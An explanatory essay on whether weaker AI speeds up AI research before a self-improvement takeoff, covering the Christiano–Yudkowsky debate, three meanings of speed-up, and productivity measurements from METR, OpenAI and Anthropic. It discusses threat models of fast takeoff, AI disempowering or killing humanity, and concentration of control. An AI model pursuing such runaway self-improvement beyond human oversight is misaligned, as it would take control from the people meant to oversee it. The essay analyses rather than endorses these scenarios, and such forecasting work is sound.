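# Will weaker AI speed up AI research before a self-improvement takeoff?

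## The disagreement over what comes before a self-improvement takeoff

Recursive self-improvement is AI improving AI, with each improved system better able to make the next improvement. This process could take AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it, in a period called a takeoff. A "fast" takeoff is more abrupt than a "slow" one, though authors differ a good deal on where to divide the two.

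Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend), argues that any AI able to improve AI very quickly will have slightly worse predecessors, which will already have sped up AI research before a takeoff begins. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), agrees that there will be predecessors but denies that they need to have accomplished much.

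### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good set out the idea of an "intelligence explosion" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can. The resulting intelligence explosion would leave human intelligence far behind, so Good called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make". Yudkowsky (2013) quotes the key paragraph in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

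Good did not work out how much improvement each round would bring. If improvements get harder to find faster than the designers get cleverer, the process gradually stops. Yudkowsky sketches three cases. In a "fizzle", an AI that puts an amount of work *w* into improving itself gets back roughly log(*w*). Reinvesting that yields barely more, so its progress levels off almost at once. In a "combustion", AIs add to the world's research much as additional clever people would, and growth rates climb gradually. In an "explosion", an AI can turn its gains directly into larger, faster or better-designed minds, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory, and it pulls ahead of everyone else.

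The cases differ in feedback strength, which is how much further progress one unit of AI progress causes through AI's help with research. When feedback strength is above one, the loop sustains itself.

Good also started from a machine that already outperforms everyone at everything, so he didn't need to consider what a somewhat weaker precursor would have been doing the year before. But a system that can write a quarter of a laboratory's code also improves AI a little, even if it surpasses no one at anything else. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about the period when only these weaker systems exist.

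### How the dispute arose

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson first debated this on a blog in 2008. According to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Hanson expected something like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with inventions building on one another over decades or longer. Yudkowsky expected the transition to take between a few hours and a few years, depending on when one starts counting. Hanson also thought that the first AIs would be uploaded human brains, which now looks wrong because machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading.

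Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, who side with Yudkowsky, say in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (2022) that self-improvement got so much attention at the time because it was a reply to people who thought AI could not get far past humans, or that growth would carry on as before. Ray Kurzweil, for instance, expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistor density, to continue at its old pace even after AIs joined the research. Yudkowsky replied with a thought experiment about minds running a million times faster than ours. They would get through a year of thinking in 31 seconds, so he asked why they would still need a year and a half to produce the next generation of chips.

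A commenter under the post objects that this makes the idea sound like a debating move, when MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, had planned to build a self-improving "seed AI". The objection seems fair, and Soares and Bensinger say that seed AI was one of Yudkowsky's top guesses before deep learning took over. This matters to the dispute because a seed AI would be small and clean, would understand its own code and could do most of the work of improving itself, whereas deep learning has produced large, opaque systems that people use as assistants. Soares and Bensinger now think humans may "fumble their way" to very powerful AI before it does much self-improvement.

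Christiano argued the gradualist side in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world economic output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Output now takes around 25 years to double, so even his slow takeoff would be far faster than the growth people are used to. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, a later post on the blog where Alexander's account appeared, also criticizes the term "slow takeoff" because it can describe a fast one.

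On 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky criticized the essay section by section in a chat channel, then debated Christiano live. The transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), came out that November. Yudkowsky rejected the economic yardstick. He expects world output to stay on its usual track until AI kills everyone, partly because regulation would keep useful AI from showing up in economic statistics. This objection to the yardstick is reasonable, but it doesn't refute Christiano's narrower claim about AI research. A laboratory could double the speed of its research while the construction industry worked at its usual pace. Whether weaker AI speeds up AI research is therefore a separate question from whether it speeds up the economy, and it bears directly on self-improvement.

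### What the two sides share

Christiano writes in the essay that an intelligence explosion seems very likely to him, and Alexander reports that Christiano gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three. His position is much closer to Yudkowsky's than to that of people who doubt the explosion. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay on the newsletter Interconnects, is a current example of that doubt. It argues that self-improvement is real but does not lead to a fast takeoff.

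Yudkowsky accepts that something slightly worse will always come first. He told Christiano that one can always find a step in the process that is continuous on some level. When Christiano wrote that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI that is great at it, Yudkowsky replied that the gap might be a month, or possibly an hour. They agree that precursors will exist but disagree about how long they will be around and how much useful research they will do in that time.

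Christiano expects weaker AI to speed up AI research a lot before a takeoff because developers are trying to make AI useful. A worse version of a useful thing is easier to build and does some of what the better version does, so people will build it as soon as it is profitable. AI that speeds up AI research slightly should therefore come first, followed by AI that speeds it up noticeably, and then AI that speeds it up a great deal. He expects AI to work at roughly the pace of human researchers at the crossover, the moment when it overtakes them.

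Yudkowsky has three replies:

- Feedback loops have thresholds. A tiny rise in feedback strength, from just under one to just over, can separate a loop that dies away from one that runs away, as it does for neutrons in a nuclear pile.
- People hold working systems back from use. Regulators, slow institutions and cautious owners can keep a capable precursor idle, so that there is a long deployment lag between its being able to do some work and its doing it.
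- Some capabilities do nothing until they are complete. Chimpanzees have nearly all of the brain machinery that humans have, and they have not got a tenth of the way to the Moon.

Christiano partly conceded the second of these. In the live exchange, he said that a hard (fast) takeoff would be very likely if people refused or were unable to use AI for AI research and then one day changed their minds.

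Alexander mostly sided with Christiano. He pictured a laboratory where interns do much of the work but still need a brilliant professor for certain problems, which suggests that one can do two thirds of research without being able to do all of it. He thought the idea that better AI brings no benefit for a long stretch and then brings everything was a more specific prediction that needed its own evidence. Forecasters on Metaculus gave Christiano's economic version of the claim a 69 per cent chance, about four points lower than before the debate. In an informal survey, on a scale from 1 (strongly Christiano) to 9 (strongly Yudkowsky), the median moved from 5 to 7.

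I don't think anyone should rely on these numbers, because the people who gave them in early 2022 had arguments and analogies but hardly any measurements of AI doing research.

### Three meanings of "faster"

Much confusion comes from people using one word for three quantities, which an example can separate. Suppose a small bakery is trying to develop a better loaf. Each trial batch takes the staff ten hours, four of them spent kneading. The owner buys a mixer that does the kneading in 24 minutes.

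The *task speed-up* is how many times faster the machine makes a given task. For kneading, it is ten.

The other six hours of work are unchanged, so a batch now takes 6.4 hours of labour instead of ten. With the mixer, the staff can do about 1.6 times as much work as they could without it. This ratio is called the *labour multiplier*.

But the bakery has one oven, which is nearly always full, so it can bake only 10% more trial batches. If the recipe improves in proportion to the number of trials, it improves 1.1 times as fast as before. This 1.1 is the *progress multiplier*. In AI, it means how many times faster AI capabilities improve than they would without AI's help, after accounting for all bottlenecks. A bottleneck is a step or input, like the bakery's oven, that limits overall progress no matter how fast everything else gets. In an AI laboratory, it may be computing power for experiments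 or human judgement about which experiments to run.

The same mixer gives speed-ups of 10, 1.6 and 1.1, and all three figures are correct because they measure different things. Similarly, a programmer who finishes a piece of code in a third of the usual time has a task speed-up of three, but we can't work out the progress multiplier from that alone.

Yudkowsky and Christiano ran into this problem. Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano's prediction would come true if a narrow AI helped lay out a chip and researchers using that chip then wrote a paper in one month instead of two. Christiano answered that he meant the overall output of the field, including the effect of any bottlenecks that occur in practice, so that "the entire system is achieving twice as much". His claim is about the progress multiplier, which is the hardest of the three to measure.

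### Why the answer matters

If weaker AI visibly speeds up research first, people will have some warning before a takeoff. Alexander writes that they could use this time to test systems slightly below human level, watch how these respond, and involve governments before the situation becomes desperate. If the takeoff comes without warning, safety researchers would have to get their methods right in advance, for a kind of system nobody had yet been able to study. A sudden takeoff would also tend to give control to whoever has the first such AI, while a gradual one would leave many companies and states competing for it.

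A visible acceleration would give institutions a chance to respond, but Yudkowsky doubts they would make much use of it. He pointed to Covid, when regulators kept working slowly and rich countries did not rush to build more vaccine factories once they had mostly secured their own supply. A gradual takeoff is not obviously safer, either. Alexander ends with a comment from Raemon, who finds it potentially more frightening because partial upheavals could overturn any careful plan before anyone could carry it out.

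The first step in judging the dispute is to state Christiano's claim precisely enough that evidence could refute it. Yudkowsky complained that its premises could come true in many ways without the conclusion following, and he had a point about the loose versions. The next step is to measure any speed-up, first on single research tasks, where it is fairly easy to observe, and then in AI progress as a whole, where it is not. Yudkowsky's three replies can then be tested against the measurements. It makes sense to start with unfinished capabilities, because if precursors cannot help with research, it hardly matters whether anyone deploys them. Deployment lags come second. The threshold comes last because present-day acceleration is weakest as evidence there, since a loop slightly short of sustaining itself and one slightly past that point can look much alike for a while. The final step is to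 work out how early acceleration would affect the shape of a takeoff.

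## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

Christiano's claim about AI research comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

1. AI's usefulness for AI research rises continuously. Systems that help a little come before systems that help a lot.
2. People use AI for research as it becomes useful.
3. So AI overtakes human researchers when it is about as fast as they are at improving AI, not when it is vastly faster.

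### What the premises mean

A "slightly worse AI" could mean one with nearly all the same parts or one with nearly the same abilities. Yudkowsky mostly argued against the version about parts. In his live debate with Christiano, he said that an AI with 19 of the 20 critical insights need not have 95% of the ability. He asked where to find the cryptocurrency that came out a year before Bitcoin with all but one of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. Christiano replied that he had no strong view about shared technology, and that he meant earlier systems could do nearly everything the decisive system can do. This makes his claim easier to refute, because nobody can defend it afterwards by pointing to an earlier system that shared most of the code but did no useful research.

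Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, expects the usefulness of AI to rise continuously because developers work on it directly. By contrast, he argues, evolution did not select animals for usefulness, so their usefulness could jump without warning.

That reasoning applies only where many people have been working on a problem for a while. Christiano's own figures for the board game Go show that progress can jump when they haven't. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, rated its AlphaZero system about 3,200 points above a program from 2012. That gain would have taken 16 years at the usual rate, but it took roughly five. After allowing for extra computing power and some flaws in the ratings, Christiano's best guess was that AlphaZero came about ten years ahead of schedule.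 He attributed this to how little effort had gone into Go before a large laboratory took it up, and he granted that if AI improved AI the way AlphaZero improved at Go, the improvement would be extremely fast.

So the premise about continuous usefulness depends on investment already being heavy before the crucial period. Christiano said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if the field spent $1 trillion on research in a single year, after spending $100 billion in its whole history up to then.

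Even with heavy investment, individual abilities can appear suddenly. In the comments under Soares and Bensinger's post, Christiano wrote that AI would develop better designs slightly faster than people before it did so radically faster. A commenter objected that language models get better at predicting text fairly smoothly, while particular skills emerge abruptly. The first model able to write a useful paper combining two fields might have five good ideas, and there is no reason to expect an earlier model with half a good idea. A possible defence of the premise is that AI research consists of many tasks, so sudden gains on single tasks average out unless many of them arrive together.

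The premise about use is the more likely of the two to fail, and Christiano himself has said that a fast takeoff would be likely if people refused for a long time to use AI for research.

### Why AI would overtake people at their own pace

The argument is that if AI improves continuously, the first system to overtake human researchers at improving AI must be only slightly faster than they are. Suppose human researchers take a year to double AI's capability, and AI takes over the research only once it can double its own capability in ten seconds. An earlier version would have needed a minute, one before that a day, and one before that six months. But the six-month version was already twice as fast as the researchers, so it would have taken over first. The same reasoning applies to any system much faster than people.

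Christiano compared this to cultural evolution overtaking genetic evolution. He argued that culture overtakes when the two are equally fast, so nobody would predict that it must first become infinitely fast. Yudkowsky was not persuaded, and asked exactly when in our ancestors' history their intelligence had been as fast as natural selection.

To illustrate the crossover, suppose human researchers contribute one unit of progress every year, while AI's contribution starts at an eighth of a unit and doubles yearly.

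| Year | People | AI | Total | Rise on the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/8 | 1.125 | |
| 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1.25 | 11% |
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1.5 | 20% |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 33% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 67% |

The total is the progress multiplier. Progress speeds up by a larger percentage each year, both before and after the crossover in year 3, with no jump that year. It would be hard to identify the crossover year from the totals alone.

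In the early rows, a precursor's effect is small enough to be easily missed or attributed to something else. Between year 0 and year 1, AI becomes twice as useful, but the field as a whole moves only 11% faster.

The example assumes that AI's contribution doubles once a year. If it doubled every month, it would still equal people's contribution at the crossover, but it would grow from an eighth of theirs to eight times theirs in six months instead of six years. If it doubled every day, this would take six days. So continuity determines what happens at the crossover but not how long the period around it lasts, and it is compatible with Yudkowsky's "month" or "hour".

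Christiano needs a further argument to predict a period of years. He argues that people do most of the work of improving AI until the crossover, so until then AI improves about as fast as people can improve it. We can observe that speed in advance. In 2021 he thought it was roughly one doubling a year, and he expected about the same speed at the crossover unless research spending was growing much faster by then.

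This is the strongest part of his case, but AI's contribution to research may not double every year even if the efficiency of AI software does. If a system contributes nothing until it gains some last ability, just as an engine won't run without an essential part, its contribution could go from nothing to a great deal during one ordinary year of improvement.

Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, joined the conversation a week after the live debate. She, Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed how long a given AI would take to "foom", or improve itself to far beyond human level, without human help. A weak enough system would never do so, so its time is infinite. Cotra suggested that, as AI improves, Yudkowsky expects the time to drop from infinity to a fairly small number, while Christiano expects it to drop to a fairly large number and then keep falling. Christiano agreed that this was probably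 the main disagreement.

All sides accepted that an AI able to do it in two years would come before one able to do it in two hours, but they disagreed about whether the gap would be more than two years. Christiano guessed that the time halves every year. Getting from two years to two hours takes about 13 halvings, or 13 years on his guess, so the slower system would have more than enough time to finish before the faster one existed. If the whole drop happens within a few months, the backwards argument fails, because faster versions would arrive before the six-month version that should have taken over first had time to do it.

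### The "2x" marker

In the live debate, Christiano proposed a milestone to look for. He said that at some point there will be an AI that makes people and AI together "2x as good at further AI progress", which means the progress multiplier reaches two.

In the table, this happens exactly at the crossover, because the contributions of people and AI are just added together. Christiano thinks people and AI will more likely make each other more productive. In that case the milestone could come before the crossover, since researchers might work twice as fast with an AI that would make no progress on its own. The most extreme fast takeoff he finds plausible is one where the contributions just add and earlier AI has had no effect on the physical economy.

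He then suggested that research might double in speed again after another six months, again after three more, and so on. The gaps add up to

6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 12 months.

The sum never passes 12, however many terms one adds. After ten of these doublings, research would be running at 2,048 times the human pace, with about eight and a half hours of the year left. Something would presumably run out before then. But Christiano's forecast still has an explosion within a year of the milestone, rather than steady growth. It adds a period of faster and faster research beforehand.

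The gaps halve because each doubling is assumed to need the same amount of research, which a field working twice as fast completes in half the time. If each doubling needed 1.6 times as much research as the last, the gaps would be 6, 4.8, 3.84 months and so on, and would add up to 30 months. If each needed twice as much, every gap would last six months, and growth would be steady and exponential, with no explosion. Christiano wrote only that gaps of six and three months "may" happen, so the figures are tentative.

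The table gives the same one-year answer once it includes feedback. As it stands, AI's contribution goes on doubling once a year even when research is moving five times as fast. Suppose instead that the contribution, *a*, grows in proportion to the total speed of research, so that

d*a*/d*t* = *k* · *a* · (1 + *a*),

where *k* is the rate at which it grows when people do nearly all the work. Then AI's share of all progress, *a*/(1 + *a*), grows at the constant rate *k*, which means that it doubles every year. From a start of 1/9 it goes to 2/9, 4/9 and 8/9, and the yearly totals are 1.125, 1.29, 1.8 and 9. AI's share reaches one half, the crossover, after about two years and two months. One year later it would reach the whole, which could only happen if AI's contribution were infinite. The curve is steep by then, but it still passes through the crossover without a jump.

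### Faster at what?

Christiano would count Yudkowsky's narrow chip-design program only if it doubled the speed of the whole field. Yudkowsky therefore raised a case in which AI sped up every part of research except the journal editors who approve papers. He asked whether the forecast would have failed in that case, and whether a takeoff would then be ruled out.

Christiano said no, because he was allowing for realistic bottlenecks. Yudkowsky replied that if a human gatekeeper ever became the main bottleneck, nothing could fulfil the forecast. Christiano agreed and said that in this case "I will have been wrong".

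Slow journal editors mostly don't delay improvements in AI, because a laboratory can use its own result the day it gets it. If they did delay every improvement, the progress multiplier would stay low and Christiano's prediction would be wrong.

Testing the claim also requires measuring the speed of the field, which Yudkowsky doubted anyone could do. He had a rough feeling that AI had moved faster in 2015–2017 than in 2018–2020, but he didn't know what quantity to plot on a graph of progress. Christiano suggested either tracking how much computing power a fixed task requires as methods improve, or holding spending fixed and tracking the quality of the results. He cited OpenAI figures in which the computing power needed to train a system for a standard image-recognition test halved in a little over a year. Yudkowsky said that this would be cool to measure, but not obviously relevant to anything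 important.

Yudkowsky may be right that no single measure captures everything important. He also wondered whether ratings far above human level still measure the same thing, and Christiano agreed that they become extremely problematic there. But if the speed of AI progress means nothing, then Yudkowsky's own expectation, that mediocre self-improvement might come only a month before great self-improvement, is just as hard to test as Christiano's. Imperfect measures that both sides accept in advance are better than none, provided that people use several and note when their results differ.

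### AI research compared with other work

In 2022, in the comments under Soares and Bensinger's post, Christiano asked why AI should become good at AI research unusually early. AI research is one of many kinds of work, so if AI reaches human level in most of them at around the same time, it should reach human level in AI research around then too. He expected a good deal of spread. He said that AI would already be superhuman at between 15% and 60% of tasks when it became superhuman at AI research, a made-up range that he thought had an even chance of being right.

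This matters because an AI that was good at AI research and not much else could start a takeoff in a world that otherwise looked like today's. Christiano expects the world to have changed a lot by then. When AI is doubling the pace of AI research, he expects similar systems to be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year in other fields, and his median guess was about a trillion. This forecast would be wrong if AI doubled the pace of AI research while producing almost no value elsewhere.

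Christiano traced the opposite expectation to an idea in Yudkowsky's older writing. The idea was that humans are bad programmers for their intelligence because they have brain areas specialized for seeing but none for code, so an AI built differently might be enormously better. Christiano thought this did not fit modern systems well, because they learn to program in much the same style as people and with the same tools.

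Soares replied that his view did not depend on self-improvement. He expects AI to cross some threshold like the one that humans crossed and chimpanzees didn't, and the ability to self-improve is only one candidate for it. He said he would be surprised if coding assistants improved smoothly until they could program something as complex as Twitter entirely by themselves. He also conceded that every small step is slight evidence for Christiano's view over his own, since Christiano's view predicts the next small step more firmly.

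AI research could also be automated later than other work. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* argues that large research projects are full of "dark matter", work that fits no neat category of task. It therefore rejects forecasts that extend the trend in the length of software tasks AI can finish to whole research projects. For now, it recommends pairing AI with researchers so that they get feedback on their ideas sooner. If this is right, AI will take a long time to replace researchers but could speed them up well before that.

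Christiano states his position most bluntly in his 2022 essay *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He denies that being smart enough to improve itself is a crucial threshold for an AI, because AI systems will get better at self-improvement gradually. He also accepts much of Yudkowsky's pessimism. He thinks that powerful AI has a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, and that there may be no "fire alarm", that is, no moment that makes everyone agree that the danger is close. So he doesn't expect a visible acceleration to convince everybody, even if it comes years in advance.

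### Three claims that can fail separately

People who say that weaker AI will come first often mean three things at once:

- Precursors speed up AI research.
- They do so long enough before a takeoff to matter.
- This early acceleration makes the takeoff less abrupt.

Weaker AI counts as speeding up research only if the progress multiplier rises well above one before a takeoff, and Christiano's figure of two is a sensible threshold. The clearest evidence against the claim would be several years in which AI did most research tasks well and researchers used it freely, but AI progress was no faster than spending and computing power could explain. A takeoff that began with the multiplier still close to one would refute the claim outright, but too late to be of much use. The claim would also be false if laboratories didn't use their AI, but because of slow deployment rather than a lack of ability.

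To test the claim, we have to specify how long is "long enough to matter". Christiano's series allows about a year between a multiplier of two and the end of the series, plus however long it takes to reach two. A year might be enough to study a few generations of systems and pass an emergency law, but a month would not. If AI's contribution to research went from slight to dominant within weeks, or doubled every month while people were still doing most of the work, that would be evidence against his view. Researchers can check this before any takeoff, but they have to measure AI's contribution itself because, as the table shows, the field's total speed hardly changes at first.

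Weaker AI might speed up research for years without making the takeoff more gradual. A comment on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, a later retrospective on that essay, predicts gradual, predictable improvement followed by a jump to superintelligence, unless something interrupts it. Evidence for this view would be a multiplier that climbed steadily for years and then suddenly rose far above its trend, with no matching jump in spending or computing power. Measurements taken during the steady climb can't rule that out. A slow takeoff wouldn't by itself prove Christiano right either, because it might be slow only because chip factories take years to build.

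Evidence from before a takeoff also tests Christiano's view more severely than Yudkowsky's. In 2021 Christiano guessed that Codex, OpenAI's early code-writing model, would quickly reach some income below $10 million a year and then double it annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead within two and programmers everywhere adopted it. A view that allows for such different outcomes loses little credibility when progress is smooth. If another year of smooth progress has a probability of 80% on Christiano's view and 50% on Yudkowsky's, each such year multiplies the odds in Christiano's favour by 1.6, and five multiply them by about ten. Even that overstates the evidence, because one smooth year makes the next more likely on either view, so the five years are not independent.

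## Measuring how much AI speeds up research tasks

Christiano's claim is about the progress multiplier, but most published measurements cover single tasks. They come from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, and from OpenAI and Anthropic (the maker of the Claude models), which measure their own staff. The results range from a 19% slowdown to a 52-fold speed-up, largely because people have measured very different things.

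### Randomized trials

METR ran the most careful of these studies between February and June 2025. Experienced open-source programmers listed tasks they were about to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The programmers then recorded how long each task took. When people choose for themselves, they use AI where it works well, so without random assignment the comparison would confuse the effect of AI with differences between the tasks.

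Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), which is a task speed-up of 1/1.19, or 0.84. Yet the programmers thought AI was making them faster (Bowley, 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*). In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, one participant objected to some readings of the trial, but found the result plausible for the selected tasks and the models of early 2025, mainly Claude 3.5 and 3.7. They were less confident about feeling faster since then.

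Those models are long out of date. METR began a second round in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut task times by 18% for the returning programmers and by 4% for the new ones, which means speed-ups of about 1.22 and 1.04 times. Both confidence intervals include zero effect.

METR doesn't trust these figures, because by then many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they were leaving out tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it, so the study missed those tenfold speed-ups. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

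For example, suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand, and AI cuts seven of them to nine hours and the other three to one hour. All ten then take 66 hours instead of 100, a speed-up of 1.5. If the programmer keeps the three tasks that AI speeds up most out of the trial, the measured speed-up is only 1.1.

METR thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound. Bowley is right to criticize people who quote the second round as an 18% productivity gain, though the true figure may well be higher. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to correct for the missing tasks and people. It uses values deliberately chosen to favour large speed-ups and still gets only about 20%.

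Some programmers also ran several AI agents (systems that carry out many steps by themselves) and did unrelated work while they waited, so they struggled to say how long a task had taken. One programmer never finished any of the tasks that METR had told them to do without AI. METR is considering assigning each person to work either always with AI or always without it. That would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but it would drive away even more of those who refuse to work without AI.

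Open-source maintenance also differs from AI research, where people spend part of their time waiting for experiments. We would learn much more from a similar trial inside a leading AI laboratory.

### How often agents succeed

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) instead measures whether agents succeed at the work OpenAI's researchers give them. An AI classifier judged the outcomes of working sessions, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long it estimated a person would need for them. It counted only tasks where it could find evidence of what had happened, and left out uncertain cases. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

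OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), uses an updated method and reports how often agents succeeded without human intervention. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), success rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Because the method changed, these figures and September's do not form a single series.

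Success varies widely with the kind of work. The figures below come from four accounts of the November report: EconoTimes, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) and the Russian-language *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

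| Kind of work | Estimated success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference (running finished models) | 25% |

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. If they had delegated only inference code in March, then 40% monitoring and 60% inference code in October, the overall success rate would have risen from 25% to about 47% even if the agents had not improved. A shift that large is unlikely, but a smaller one could account for part of the rise. Changes in the tasks could also hide some of the agents' improvement, because OpenAI found that researchers delegated longer and higher-level work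 over the course of the year, which would be harder to complete.

Measured success rates also depend on who judges the work. At Anthropic, a Claude model decides whether a session clearly succeeded without corrections. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, by this standard, Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. This rate isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's results for its agents, because the two companies sort their tasks differently and each designed its own grading. An AI judge may also miss some of the mistakes in work that looks finished, which TechRadar reports can need substantial correction.

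Human experts have been harsher. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which agents got six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing and model use, to answer the main questions of two unpublished AI papers. The papers' original authors rejected both of the agents' attempts. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but quickly dropped them based on poor or synthetic data. The sample is very small, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the attempts. But the test measures judgement over a whole project, which success rates on shorter tasks largely don't capture.

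In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from OpenAI's data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks that would take a person up to about 16 minutes, even after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. For Google, the figure is about nine minutes. He concludes that AI is far less capable in real work than popular forecasts assume.

That is good evidence about what agents can do alone, but an agent can save a researcher time even if it fails more often than not. Suppose a task takes a researcher six hours, an agent succeeds at it 35% of the time, and checking the result takes half an hour. The researcher always spends the half hour checking and does the task by hand in the 65% of cases where the agent fails. The task then takes 4.4 hours on average, a speed-up of about 1.4 times. At a 13% success rate, the speed-up would be only 1.05 times. If checking took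 more than 2.1 hours, using the agent would waste time even at a 35% success rate.

The calculation assumes that checking always catches a failure and that failed attempts are worthless. *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* argues that people and AI can also speed each other up by doing different parts of the work. The title overstates the case, because success rates can help us estimate acceleration once we know how long checking takes. OpenAI's headline success rates don't include checking time.

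### Tests with a fixed goal

A fixed test avoids the problem of changing tasks. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. Anthropic says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

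The 52 measures the speed of the code, not of research. To calculate how much AI sped up the task, we would need to know how long a person would take to reach the same result, and we can't get that from the four-to-eight-hour figure. The 52 also depends on how inefficient the starting code was. Engineers at a large laboratory have presumably already fixed most of the easy inefficiencies in the code they use for their main models.

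*Does AI speed up research?* describes a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR that explains why such gains may not last. They compare an agent to a robot that can pick apples only up to a certain height. It may find apples that people missed, but it can't reach the higher ones, so its returns diminish sharply. If this is right, a large gain on fresh code is weak evidence of how much the same agent would improve code that experts have worked on for years.

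Anthropic has also tried a more open-ended problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score is the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of it in a week. Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing power. That is around ten times the 80 or so hours two people would work in a normal week, though the agents could work in parallel. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

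In another test, Anthropic selected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred the suggestions of Anthropic's best November 2025 model to what the researcher did 51% of the time, and those of Mythos Preview 64% of the time. The improvement is interesting, but the 64% doesn't mean that Claude has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff, because Anthropic chose moments when people had done badly.

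Fixed tests also tend to use well-defined tasks that a program can mark. Naam estimated the length of task that AI could finish with 80% reliability, and his figure from benchmark scores was 33 times the one he had found for OpenAI's real work. Such tests are useful for comparing models, but much less useful for estimating how much time a model saves.

### From a faster task to a faster week

Even when a task really does become ten times faster, the labour multiplier can be far smaller, as with the bakery's mixer. In research, the multiplier is also easy to misjudge. A researcher might have 40 hours of work planned for the week, including ten for plotting results and writing small data scripts. An agent makes that part ten times faster.

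The ten hours of tasks given to the agent now take one hour, so the week's work takes 31 hours. The labour multiplier is 40/31, or about 1.3. The researcher chose those tasks for the agent because it does them well, and the other 30 hours of work go no faster than before. If the researcher also spends three hours reading and correcting the scripts, the week's work takes 34 hours and the multiplier falls to about 1.2.

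That leaves six hours free, and the researcher uses them to have the agent build six small dashboards. Each takes an hour, including checks, and would have taken ten hours by hand. If each dashboard counts as ten hours of work, the researcher has done 40 + 60 = 100 hours' worth in a 40-hour week, and the multiplier seems to be 2.5. But without the agent nobody would have built the dashboards, because they weren't worth ten hours each. If each was worth two hours of the researcher's ordinary work, the week's output was 40 + 12 = 52 hours' worth and the multiplier was 1.3.

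So the same week can yield a figure of 10, 1.2, 1.3 or 2.5. Anthropic's own account includes a case like the dashboards. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. But Anthropic says the work wouldn't have happened otherwise, so the fixes, though clearly useful, didn't save the company four years of labour.

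### What staff report

Surveys are one attempt to measure the labour multiplier directly. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with having no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The question was about the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most extra work such as dashboards.

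Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower. METR warns that people's reports of very high speed-ups can be quite unreliable, and the programmers in its 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. A higher figure from a more informal poll would deserve even less weight.

OpenAI asked a better question when it surveyed 101 members of its research organization about what they would give up for three months to keep their frontier coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power. If a team with agents and 60% of its people gets as much done as the full team without agents, the labour multiplier is 1/0.6, or about 1.7. By the same arithmetic, someone who really thought that AI quadrupled their team's work should be willing to give up 75% of the team.

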